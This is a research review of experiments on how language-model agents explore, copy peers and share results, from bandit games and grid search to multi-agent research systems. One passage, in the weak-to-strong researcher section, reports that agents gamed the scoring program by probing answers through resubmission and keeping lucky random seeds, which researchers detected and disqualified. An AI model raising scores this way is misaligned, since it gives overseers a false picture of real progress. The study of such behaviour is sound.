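Experiments on searching and copying resemble research more than public goods games do, because an agent that tries something new gives up a turn, part of its token allowance, or the reward from a familiar option. The main study of language models is based on a computer tournament that tested when copying is worthwhile.

### The social-learning tournament

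*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) describes a tournament with a €10,000 prize for the best strategy for learning in a changing environment. It received 104 entries, each of which controlled simulated agents with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and any payoff could change from one round to the next. In each round, an agent could innovate, which revealed the exact payoff of a behaviour it didn't know; observe, which revealed, with some errors, another agent's behaviour and payoff; or exploit, which meant performing a behaviour it already knew. Only exploiting earned a payoff. Agents died at random, and those that had earned more per round were more likely to leave offspring with the same strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation.

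In the tournament, strategies did better the more they relied on observing for their learning, and the best ones hardly innovated. Most theory at the time had predicted that successful strategies would mix the two. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information.

Copying took one round, the same as innovating, and was less accurate. It still succeeded because agents usually perform the best behaviour they know, so a copier benefits from their selection. If the average payoff is 1, a behaviour found by innovating is worth 1 on average, but an agent that has tried five behaviours and performs the best of them demonstrates one worth 2.28 on average.

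Successful strategies also spent few rounds learning, and learned mainly when payoffs had just dropped. Strategies that sometimes waited too long before they first earned anything did badly.

The tournament scored strategies by how far they spread, so it doesn't show that a population of copiers does well. A strategy can spread by benefiting from other agents' searching, as copying does in Rogers's paradox. Errors also helped the copiers, because an agent that misread another's behaviour could end up with one that nobody was using. New behaviours could therefore enter the population even when nobody innovated.

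### People playing strategic bandits

People who search less when they can watch others may be free-riding, or they may be playing badly. To distinguish the two, Hoelzemann and Klein ran their exponential bandit in two versions, with groups of two or three. The strategic version followed the model, so each member could learn from the others' results. In the control version, each member's risky option was good or bad independently of the others', so the others' results were useless. Ordinary mistakes should occur in both versions, but free-riding should occur only in the strategic one.

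People experimented less in the strategic version, including at the beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding, and they earned more. Hoelzemann and Klein's supplement (2021) reports significantly less experimentation in five of the six games, for both pairs and groups of three. In the sixth, one player had a success after nine seconds, which left the others with little reason to wait for information.

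Whether people took turns as producers is less certain. In the strategic version, they switched between the options more often, and groups spent more of the time with exactly one member searching. Neither difference should appear in the best equilibrium, where everyone searches until the point at which a lone player would stop. Hoelzemann and Klein conclude that the behaviour fits the equilibria in which players take turns.

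But some of the increase in time with a lone searcher could arise without coordination, simply because people searched less. If two players each search 90% of the time, independently of each other, exactly one of them is searching 18% of the time. If both cut back to 60%, that figure rises to 48%. The more frequent switching is better evidence of turn-taking, but it doesn't show that players had settled on whose turn it was.

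Another experiment, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, found that people anticipated the chance to free-ride, but its statistical estimates attribute at least part of the shortfall in experimentation to errors in decision-making.

### Ten agents and 25 options

The first part of Jha and colleagues' study, the game with 25 options, adapts the tournament for language models. They made two main changes. First, trying an option both earns its payoff and reveals information about it, so there is no separate move for innovating. Second, looking at a peer uses some of the agent's token allowance instead of taking up the round. Unused tokens expire at the end of the round, and an agent that runs out before choosing earns nothing.

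Jha and colleagues first ran algorithms that don't use a language model, to check that peers had useful information to offer. A lone algorithm followed the upper confidence bound rule, choosing the option with the highest plausible payoff. The social version applied the same rule twice, first to decide whether to consult a peer and which one, then to choose an option. Over 100 rounds, each social agent earned 25.7 more than a lone one, or about 0.26 per round, mainly by finding good options sooner. By the last round, the lone algorithm earned an average of 0.25 less per choice than the best option, and the social one 0.11 less. The social version's advantage remained when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, but was smaller when they changed every ten.

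Unlike the language models, the algorithms in this baseline use no tokens, so looking at a peer gives them an extra result to learn from with no tradeoff. Their gain shows that the information is useful, but not that it justifies the tokens a language model uses to get it.

The three language models were all fairly small ones that anyone can download. The table shows how their results changed when they could see their peers:

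| Model | Reward per round at equal token use (standard error) | Total reward over 100 rounds | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 (0.33) | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 (0.34) | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 (0.45) | −20.7% | −52% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences at equal token use is statistically significant, and GPT-OSS-20B's fall in reward per token is the only significant one. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much reward with peers as without, so their reward per token fell mostly because they used more tokens. GPT-OSS-20B also earned less reward with peers.

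The agents usually copied good options. When a GPT-OSS-20B agent used a copied option and had also found some of its own, the copied one had the higher average payoff 93% of the time. But the group soon settled on a few options and stopped trying the rest, so it found fewer new ones to copy. Qwen's groups also tried fewer options for much of the game, but their more obvious problem was that agents reasoned at length about whether to look at a peer, and which one, and ran out of tokens before choosing. They completed a choice in 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for Qwen agents working alone.

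A narrower search doesn't always reduce earnings. In a version with practically unlimited options, all three models discovered fewer options for themselves when they could see peers. But GPT-OSS-20B earned 0.82 more per round with peers when payoffs stayed the same (standard error 0.47).

### Reserving tokens and forcing search

Jha and colleagues tested one fix for running out of tokens and another for searching too narrowly, applying each equally to agents with and without visible peers. If these two problems fully explained why agents with visible peers did worse, the fixes should have let them catch up.

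The first fix reserved half of each agent's tokens for its choice. Among Qwen agents with peers, this added 19.5 percentage points to the share of rounds in which they completed a choice. With this fix, Qwen and Ministral earned slightly more with peers than without, but GPT-OSS-20B still did worse with peers.

The second fix blocked agents from looking at peers in a random 15% of cases and made them choose an option they had neither tried nor seen, if any remained. GPT-OSS-20B's groups then used about 1.3 more distinct options, but seeing peers still gave no reliable advantage.

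With Ministral, the second fix raised loners' reward by 1.03 per round, compared with 0.33 for agents that could see peers. One possible reason is that the forced search used up tokens. The share of rounds with a completed choice fell by 12 percentage points in the groups and by less than 4 among loners.

Another of the study's experiments shows that an unfair comparison can make copying look useful. Agents scheduled jobs using one of eight written procedures. At first, agents with peers could copy better procedures, while those without peers had to keep the one they started with. The agents with peers did better, but most of that advantage disappeared when Jha and colleagues let every agent acquire any of the eight procedures.

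### Agents that write and copy skill files

Researchers can improve on a finding after they copy it, which a bandit's fixed options don't allow. In the second part of the study, agents could copy skill files and then improve them. Skill files are written instructions that a model reads while doing a task. The tasks came from a benchmark in which every answer must satisfy several constraints that software can check.

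Each group had five agents that ran the same model, either GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash, and started with the same file. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a file, test one again on 100 training examples, copy the file a peer had just used, or leave its collection unchanged. It could then use any file in its collection for its next task. Jha and colleagues ran six groups for each model and condition, and measured progress on 200 other examples.

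At equal token use, seeing peers raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for GLM, and neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-OSS-120B's agents copied in 36% of rounds, throughout the run, and saved a third of their learning tokens by making fewer revisions of their own. Part of this saving came from the experiment's design, because a new revision had to go through all 100 training examples, while a copied file already had a score. GLM's agents copied in only 8% of rounds, mostly early. Their accuracy over the run averaged 1.3 points higher than that of agents working alone, but the gap had nearly closed by the end.

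Jha and colleagues tested whether a little early copying is enough, as GLM's early lead had suggested it might be. They made each agent copy exactly four times, either all within the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. GLM's groups that spread the copying out finished 2.4 points above those that copied early and 3.0 points above loners. They had more to gain from copying, because 96% of the files they copied differed from the starting file, compared with 79% for the early copiers. GPT-OSS-120B's results were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant.

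Jha and colleagues also traced the files in use at the end back to the first revisions of the starting file. In GPT-OSS-120B's groups, all five files descended from the same first revision, whereas the files of five loners descended from 4.8 different first revisions on average. For GLM, the average was 2.3 in groups and five among loners. Agents did build on what they copied, as 83% of GPT-OSS-120B's final files and 57% of GLM's had been copied and then revised at some point in their history.

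But copying didn't lead to longer chains of improvement. A final file had 3.5 revisions behind it in GPT-OSS-120B's groups and 3.7 among its loners, and the figures for GLM were 5.6 and 5.7. The groups had fewer starting points but didn't build further on them. This convergence didn't measurably lower their accuracy, but if all five files descend from one revision, a flaw that the tests miss could end up in all of them.

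Simple rules benefited more from copying than the language models did. In one condition, a random draw decided each round whether an agent would revise its own file or copy a particular peer's. In another, the upper confidence bound rule decided. Both used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than a program that only revised its own files, and finished within about one percentage point of its accuracy. At equal token use with GLM, the random rule was 1.6 points more accurate than that program, a difference that is significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing peers by the upper confidence bound rule had no clear advantage over choosing at random, perhaps because copying had left all the peers with nearly identical files.

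### Searching a landscape

In the bandit experiment, every agent could look at any other. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) limited each agent to three neighbours, following an earlier experiment with people. Sixteen copies of GPT-OSS-120B searched a grid of 101 by 101 points for 15 rounds. Each point had a hidden payoff of up to 100, and nearby points tended to have similar payoffs. Each agent tried to maximise its own total and could see every point its neighbours had chosen and what they had earned.

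Without further instructions, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. The centre is a reasonable first guess for one agent, but sixteen agents that all start there learn the payoff of only one point. He and colleagues then added an instruction to choose the first point at random, which raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.4 points. The choice among eight networks made a difference of less than 3 points for any type of artificial agent.

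They also tested two algorithms that estimate the payoff of every point from the results seen so far, then favour points that look promising or uncertain. The ranges in the table cover three levels of difficulty:

| Searcher | Average payoff in the last round | Groups that found a payoff of at least 99 | Choices close to a neighbour's previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, standard prompt | 84–91 | 25–54% | 77% |
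| GPT-OSS-120B, random first choice | 93–97 | 62–76% | 86% |
| The two algorithms | 97–100 | 91–99% | 74–75% |

The algorithms copied about as often as the language model with the standard prompt but found the highest point far more often, so a high rate of copying is not a sign that a group searched too little. Once a group has found the highest point, its members should all stay there, and the measure counts this as copying.

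The correlation between how much agents copied and how much they earned was 0.87 to 0.90 for the algorithms, but only 0.25 for the language model with the standard prompt and 0.42 with a random start. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the models imitated their neighbours' positions without giving enough weight to payoffs. Part of the gap may reflect the algorithms' greater success, since an agent that finds the top and stays there scores highly on both copying and earnings.

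People in the original experiment copied less often, in 54% of choices, and stayed further apart. In the last round, they were still about 10 grid units from one another on average, compared with 2 or 3 for the language models and the algorithms. The people searched different landscapes from the models and algorithms, so the payoffs aren't comparable.

### Committing too early to one peer

Agents also have to learn which peers are worth consulting. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, gave an agent 50 arithmetic questions to pass on, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent could see each peer's record but not these probabilities. Across 30 runs, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one peer in the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.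 The upper confidence bound rule mostly favoured the better peer while still testing the other.

Some wrong choices are unavoidable in so short a test. Even after 25 questions to each peer, the worse peer would have the better record about 20% of the time. But the agents erred by stopping their tests after a few rounds, when the records were still poor evidence of which peer was better. After one question each, for example, the two peers have the same record half of the time.

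In a harder test, ten agents each held one passage of text, and only two of the passages were relevant to the question. The agents discussed each question for five rounds, and each agent chose one peer to consult per round. When the prompt told them to balance exploration and exploitation, they still tended to keep asking the same peer, and did worse than agents that chose at random. An agent that always asks the same peer hears directly from only one other agent, which usually doesn't hold a relevant passage. Choi and colleagues got better results from an algorithm that chose the peers and gave a bonus to those whose usefulness was uncertain.

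### Separating free-riding from weak exploration

Several of these failures can't be free-riding. When an agent chooses its first point on the grid, no other agent has found anything it could use. When it decides which of two peers should answer a question, no other agent is testing those peers for it. Ministral agents that played the bandit alone also had nobody to free-ride on, but they earned much more when the experimenters forced them to try new options, so language models can search too little even when they work alone. Qwen's unfinished rounds are a problem of budgeting tokens, since an agent that runs out loses its own reward.

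The skill-file experiment gave agents little reason to free-ride in the strict sense. An agent's reward depended only on its own tasks, and no agent used up its token allowance in any round, so it gained nothing by saving tokens. A bad revision did no harm, because the agent could keep using an older file. It gave up only the chance to copy in the same round when it revised. GPT-OSS-120B's agents did search less than they would have alone, but they probably copied because a peer's file looked better than anything they expected to write.

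GPT-OSS-20B's bandit results are the best evidence of free-riding, because its agents kept their own rewards and searched less when they could see their peers.

Even so, the rewards suggest that a self-interested agent should have searched more. With rewards like those in the experiment, the best of the 25 options gives 3.8 on average, the second best 2.8 and the others 0.8. Suppose all ten agents have settled on the second best with 90 rounds left. Ignoring random variation in the rewards, an agent that tried every other option once would lose about 2 in each of 23 rounds, or 46 in total. It would then gain 1 in each of the 67 rounds in which it used the best option, for a net gain of 21, even if everyone else copied that option without searching. It would do better still if another agent searched, so each has a reason to wait at first, but waiting stops making sense once it is clear that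 nobody is searching.

Jha and colleagues' test, which switched observation off, can't settle whether GPT-OSS-20B was free-riding, because it removed both the peers' information and the work of looking at them. A control like Hoelzemann and Klein's could separate the two. Agents could still look at their peers, but the payoffs of one agent's options would be unrelated to those of another's, and agents would be told this in the prompt. If agents then searched as widely as loners, their narrow search in the original game would be a response to useful information, as free-riding requires. If they still searched narrowly, the likelier causes would be imitation, as when Ilami and Heydari's agents moved towards whatever choices they could see, or the distraction of looking at peers.

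## What shared results do in groups of research agents

Research agents share working code, trained models and written notes. Like the agents with skill files, they can improve on what they copy. Several research groups have built systems in which a few agents work on one problem for hours or days and can see each other's findings.

In most of these systems, the agents work in parallel, each in its own workspace, so that one agent's broken program doesn't interfere with another's. Each agent submits its work to a scoring program that it can't change. The attempt and its score go into a common store, together with notes about what worked and what failed. Any agent can then continue from the best attempt so far.

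*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in which the store is a folder of past attempts, notes and skill files, which include code. The agents have no assigned roles and all start with the same instructions, which call the other agents colleagues. After each scored attempt, software reminds the agent to write a note. After five attempts in a row without improvement, it tells the agent to study the best attempts, especially those of other agents, and try something fundamentally different. Because the agents write notes partly in response to these reminders, the system is a poor test of whether they would contribute unprompted.

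In most groups of research agents, all the agents share one objective, so an agent that continues another agent's program instead of writing its own is not strictly free-riding. Sharing results can still change how widely the group searches and whether it finds more than the same agents would find working separately.

### Building on a colleague's work

In one of Qu and colleagues' tests, the agents rewrote a program to run in fewer processor cycles. The original took 147,734 cycles, and the best known version took 1,363. One agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got it down to 1,350, and a group of four reached 1,103.

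The group made 596 attempts, of which 54 set a new record. Only 36% of the attempts started from another agent's program, but they produced 66% of the records. These attempts set a record 17% of the time, which implies a rate of about 5% for attempts that started from the agent's own program.

This difference probably overstates the value of borrowing. An agent has the most reason to switch to a colleague's program when that program is the best so far, and an attempt that starts from the best program needs only a small improvement to set a new record. An agent that continues its own older program has to catch up first.

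The four agents contributed about equally. Each made between 130 and 165 attempts, and they set 14, 15, 10 and 15 records, so none of them stopped searching and simply relied on the others' results. In the second task, packing irregular shapes into a grid, the agents took code from one another in only 12% of attempts but drew on one another's notes or skills in 87% of rounds. One agent set 6 of the 13 records. This is weak evidence that the agents were starting to specialise, because if all four were equally likely to set each record, one of them would still set at least 6 of 13 in about a third of such runs.

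Larger populations of agents may divide into roles more sharply. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) reads the record of one 2026 incident as showing that about a dozen agents produced the main findings, around a hundred replicated them and some 700 used the results.

Qu and colleagues tested whether sharing helps by comparing the group with the best of four agents that worked separately. The group did better on all three tasks, and the researchers conclude that extra computing can't explain the gain. That conclusion is less certain for the cycle-reduction task. A single agent reached its final score there after 56 attempts, so four separate agents would have made roughly 224, well short of the group's 596. The agents ran until they stopped improving, so sharing may have helped mainly by giving them more to try once their own ideas ran out. That is a real benefit,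 but in a comparison with equal computing, the separate agents would have to make several hundred more attempts between them.

Part of the benefit of a common store comes from an agent's use of its own notes. An agent that works for hours forgets what it has tried, so a written record helps it even if no other agent reads it. When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and skills, its best result on the cycle-reduction task worsened from 1,350 to 1,601.

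### A team, isolated agents and a single agent

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tests a more elaborate system with and without its main features. The system normally has nine agents, three that propose experiments and six that run them. They share the current best program, called the champion, along with a log of every experiment, lists of dead ends and a forum. The agents discuss which directions look promising, form teams around them and regroup when progress stalls.

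Three of the four tasks came from biology and medicine: predicting which drugs block a heart channel, identifying how cells signal to one another, and predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in the blood. In the fourth, agents modified a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score for this task is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

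| Version of the system | Heart channel (higher is better) | Cell signalling (higher is better) | Blood proteins (higher is better) | Language model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| No proposing agents | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| No comments on one another's work | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Teams fixed in advance | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
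| Isolated agents | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

The full team did best on every task, but the feature that mattered most varied by task. On the language-model task, fixing the teams in advance did as much harm as isolating the agents completely, even though the fixed teams could still see every result. A shared record may not help much if agents can't change what they work on in response to it.

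On the language-model task, six isolated agents shared a budget of 50 experiments. Five of the six made the same first discovery within their first two experiments, which was to halve the amount of text processed between model updates. About a third of the group's experiments were duplicates. The later discoveries were in incompatible programs, and since no agent could see another's program, none could combine them.

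Most of the benefit of sharing on this task came from undoing the damage of splitting the budget. When six isolated agents split 50 experiments, each gets only about eight. Gao and colleagues also gave all 50 to Autoresearch, a single-agent system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, using the same underlying model. It reached 0.9790, which is much better than the isolated agents' 0.9833 and almost as good as the team's 0.9777.

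The remaining gap of 0.0013 could be luck. Scores from repeated runs of the same program have a standard deviation of about 0.0007. Three runs of the full team, with 62 to 75 experiments each, ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, so the single agent's score falls within the team's range. In longer runs, the single agent finished slightly ahead, with 0.9773 after 83 experiments against the team's 0.9777 after 71.

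The team did much better in a later stage of the search. Gao and colleagues gave both systems the team's program, which had already reached 0.9777, and the list of dead ends. The team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent found no improvement in 100. One of the seven was only a new measurement of the starting program, but the overall gain is several times larger than the noise. The single agent never proposed the first change that worked for the team. Several agents may therefore be most useful after one agent has found the obvious improvements, though this conclusion is tentative because each system was run only once.

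The two systems also had the same number of experiments, but the team used more tokens because its agents discuss and criticise proposals before running them. That makes sense when each experiment needs hours of expensive computing, but when experiments cost almost nothing, the single agent could have used the extra tokens to run more of them.

The table can also help separate the effect of the shared record from that of discussion. Agents that couldn't comment on one another's work could still see the champion, the log and the dead ends, whereas isolated agents saw none of these. The agents with the shared record did better on cell signalling and the language model, but the isolated agents did better on the other two tasks. On the heart-channel task, three runs of the full team averaged 0.853, the same as the isolated agents' score. Each reduced version ran only once per task, and on the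 language-model task the isolated group also had no proposing agents. The only large difference in favour of the shared record was on cell signalling, where agents with the record scored 0.908 and isolated agents scored 0.435.

Adding agents to a team didn't reliably help either. On the language-model task, teams of two, four and nine all reached about 0.9777, while a team of fourteen did worse, at 0.9821. On a task about predicting the effects of protein mutations, where higher is better, the score fell from 0.874 with two agents to 0.835 with four, 0.670 with nine and 0.506 with fourteen, which was below the single agent's 0.593. Larger teams do offer speed. Gao and colleagues estimate that, with all agents working at once, the language-model run would have taken two agents about 26 rounds and nine agents about 8.

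### Four agents, one recipe

In Zhou, Wang and colleagues' *Athanor* (2026), four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours training a small language model that had learned only to predict text. Each agent had its own eight graphics processors. The agents could read one another's notes and results and continue training one another's models. Their goal was to raise the model's average score on six tests as far as possible, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

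The average score rose from 15.9 to 67.3, level with the 66.5 of the developer's own instruction-trained version. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know about, the agents' model scored 48.2 and the developer's 47.9. Sharing probably contributed a good deal. The agents fetched models from one another 57 times, and after hour 21 every new best model combined the training of several agents. The best model trained by a single agent had scored 61.7, and combining models from different agents raised this to 65.5. But Zhou and colleagues didn't run the four agents separately, so the campaign can't show how far they would have got without sharing.

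All four agents also converged on the same public collection of worked reasoning examples within the first hour. It made up between 76% and 87% of the public data in each agent's first training set. The agents later tried two alternative approaches, which scored lower, and dropped each after one round of experiments. The common choice may have been the best one, but no experiment compared two sources of data with everything else held equal.

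Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the agents being copies of one model, which start with the same ideas about what is likely to work. The timing supports this explanation, because the first full training runs took 4.4 to 8.5 hours. An hour into the campaign, no agent had a result worth copying, although the agents could already read one another's notes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which 30 agents running the same model started a software project at the same moment and 18 of them chose exactly the same name for their branch of the code. The agents that nearly all began their search at the centre of a grid also had nobody to copy.

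Convergence like this can waste most of a group's effort. Suppose each of four agents has a 20% chance of choosing an unusually good recipe. The chance that at least one of them does is 59% if they choose independently, but only 20% if they always make the same choice. In this campaign only the team's best model counted, which the agents learned after nearly 16 hours. Three of them could have tried risky ideas and failed without hurting the final result. Instead, all four submitted models of about the same quality.

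Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) report the opposite effect in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*. Their system, ASCollab, searches large cancer datasets for findings that might deserve a laboratory test. In each round, every agent writes up a finding, alone or with help from other agents. Other agents review the reports, and the best go into a shared archive that all agents can search. The paper reports that agents changed collaborators as the search went on, and that this led to broader exploration.

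The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the systems differ in much more than sharing. Liu and colleagues gave their agents different areas of expertise and different research styles, such as a preference for exploring or for working alone, to stop them from converging too quickly. The four agents that trained the language model had no such differences.

The systems also reward different things. ASCollab has no single target, and its reviewers score reports for originality as well as rigour and importance. A finding becomes less valuable once everyone knows it, so agents have a reason to look elsewhere. Each agent also builds its own record of accepted papers and citations, which makes ASCollab an exception among these shared-objective teams and raises questions of credit. When agents train one model towards one score, a familiar recipe is as good as a new one that scores the same.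 Liu and colleagues call the first kind of search "cumulative" and the second "goal-driven". Convergence in a goal-driven search is harmful only if it comes too early, since the agents are meant to settle on the best answer.

Sharing the best result draws agents towards it, while sharing a list of failures keeps them from repeating one another. The second effect can be large among copies of one model, because they tend to have the same ideas even when they can't communicate. The isolated agents in Gao and colleagues' experiment duplicated one another more than agents with a shared record would have. In the shape-packing task, Qu and colleagues' agents kept a folder of approaches that had never worked. Sharing can therefore widen the search of identical agents, even though it narrowed the search in Jha and colleagues' skill-file experiment, where agents could see which files scored well and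 copy them.

Qu and colleagues measured variety within a group that shared everything by comparing the keywords in the titles of the agents' attempts. On the cycle-reduction task, two agents had on average 43% of their combined keywords in common. If two agents use equally many keywords, that means about 60% of each agent's keywords also appear in the other's, which doesn't support their claim that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique to it. On shape packing, where the overlap was 31%, about 47% of each agent's keywords appear in the other's, on the same assumption. The agents' searches differed, but less than the paper suggests, and there was no isolated group to compare them with.

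A direct test would run each group of agents with and without the shared record, using some groups of identical agents and some of varied ones. It would also vary whether the score rewards originality. None of these studies did all of this, so the explanation based on varied agents and rewards for originality is plausible but untested.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic compared coordinating agents with separate ones on the safety task of finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The standard method gives each agent its own section of code and runs them independently. In the alternative, 45 agents received identical instructions and a shared forum, and could choose where to look.

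With a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the two methods gave these results:

| Method | Tokens | Flaws found | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 6.5 million | 21 | about 310,000 |
| 45 coordinating agents | 27 million | 266 | about 100,000 |

The coordinating agents thus seem to have found flaws at a third of the cost. However, about half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, while the separate agents had been told to look inside it. Anthropic describes the cost per flaw within the core code as comparable. Most of the advantage may have come from the freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. Separate agents with the same freedom might have done as well, or they might all have searched the same places. The experiment can't show which, because it changed the agents' freedom to choose where to search and their ability to communicate at the same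 time.

The coordinating group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, of which 12 were also in the coordinating group's results. Running the separate agents as well would therefore have added only 9 flaws. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, but those 12 are more than half of what the separate agents found. Although the comparison favours the coordinating group, which was larger and used four times as many tokens, it gives little reason to expect much from adding the standard method of running agents separately.

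The coordinating agents kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, and they came to specialise in different types of flaw without being told to. This is the opposite of what happened with the training recipe, even though the agents were again copies of one model. The task may explain the difference, because each flaw counts only once and there is no single best flaw for every agent to pursue. The agents also didn't depend on one another's work, since a flaw missed by one agent doesn't harm another's search. When a group builds one program or trains one model, one agent's failure can damage the others' work.

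### Checking what the group shares

When agents build on one another's results, a mistaken result can mislead all of them. Anthropic's 45 agents reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Reviewing takes effort, but one check serves the whole group, while agents that don't trust the shared results have to repeat the check themselves.

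Random variation can produce mistaken results even when every agent is careful. If scores vary at random from run to run, a change to the champion that has no effect will still beat the champion's recorded score about half of the time. If the group accepts the change, later improvements have to beat a lucky score. Gao and colleagues call this "champion pollution". Their system accepts a large improvement immediately. If the improvement is small, the system repeats the run and accepts the change only if both runs beat the champion. This lowers the chance of accepting a useless change from about a half to about a third, because the champion's score usually has to be the lowest from three runs of equally good programs.

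The agents in Zhou and colleagues' campaign noticed the same problem for themselves. From the second day, they retested 23 of their best models, and 19 had scored higher in the first test than they did on average later. The difference averaged only 0.4 points, so it did little harm. The agents were less careful about their training data, checking its format, length and difficulty but rarely whether its answers were correct. All four had chosen the same main source, so they shared any errors in it, and comparing their results with one another would not have revealed those errors.

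When no program can score a result, checking it can become the slowest part of the work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe asking groups of agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had written more notes, draft papers and proofs than the two researchers could review. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months, and they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Until somebody checks the rest, other researchers are in the same position as a company reading a rival's unchecked report.

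## Assigning roles and crediting contributors in research-agent groups

A developer who runs a whole group of research agents can make them spread out by giving them different starting points, assigning tasks, recording who found what, or making them compete for computing power. These rules resemble the remedies that theory proposes for free-riding, such as rotas, prizes and exclusion. But those remedies are meant for members who gain by leaving the search to others. Research agents usually share one objective and waste effort mainly by duplicating each other's work, so a rule may help by reducing duplication rather than by discouraging free-riding.

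### Different starting directions

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, a small language model teaches a larger one. The small model judges which of two chat replies people would prefer, often wrongly, and the larger model has to learn from those judgements without seeing the correct answers. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

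(larger model's result − small model's result) / (larger model's result with correct answers − small model's result).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on correct answers. A method that brings the larger model to 70% scores 0.5.

Each of the nine agents had its own workspace and could post findings to a forum, exchange code and submit unlimited attempts to a scoring program. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. With the invented figures above, those results correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The comparison is uneven because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours, and these two tuned existing methods while the agents could invent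 new ones.

Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine had no such directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, that team reached almost three times the human score, which puts it a little below 0.69.

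Wen and colleagues also measured how widely the ideas spread. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy, which is higher when agents spread more evenly over more families. Nine agents in nine families have an entropy of 3.2 bits, six in one family and three in another have 0.9, and all nine in the same family have zero. The team with directions stayed spread out, while the team without them soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

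Nine copies of one model, like the four identical companies in a ring, have nothing to determine which of them does what. Assigning each copy a research direction solves this without reward or punishment.

The evidence for this comes from only one team of each kind. The directions came from researchers who knew which approaches were plausible, so they also gave the agents information. Giving all nine agents the full list and letting them choose would show how much of the gain came from that information and how much from spreading the agents across different directions.

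More detailed instructions seem to have done harm. In smaller development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because the pool was full of self-training ideas. Vague directions let an agent run a small test and change its plan.

### Whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere

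Some of the agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One was to change a single answer and resubmit to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Another was to train with many random seeds and keep whichever happened to score best. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten for the entire project. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, none of which they had predicted.

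The best method also worked on two kinds of task the agents hadn't optimised for, scoring 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had scored 0.78. It corrects the weak teacher's labels using the stronger model's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly by asking only for a one-word choice. The trial tested only one method, probably not the best one, so it does not show whether the others would have transferred.

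A follow-up in August 2026 set five agents to work on each of ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten that didn't reduce the model's capabilities. The best fixes also worked on tests withheld from the agents and on models more than four times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study's, although the increase in model size is probably smaller than the increase to a production model. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Because these figures compare agents with people, they don't show what a group of five gained over one agent working five times as long.

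### Assigned tasks

Different starting points don't settle who does what later. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a run of CORAL, Qu and colleagues' system in which agents share notes and past attempts. The agents were translating an XML parser into assembly language. Two of them started from the same version and chose the same next step, a check for duplicate attributes. The first agent's change raised the best score from 8.42 to 8.74. Two minutes later, the second submitted a nearly identical change and also got 8.74. It had read the shared log only at the start of its session.

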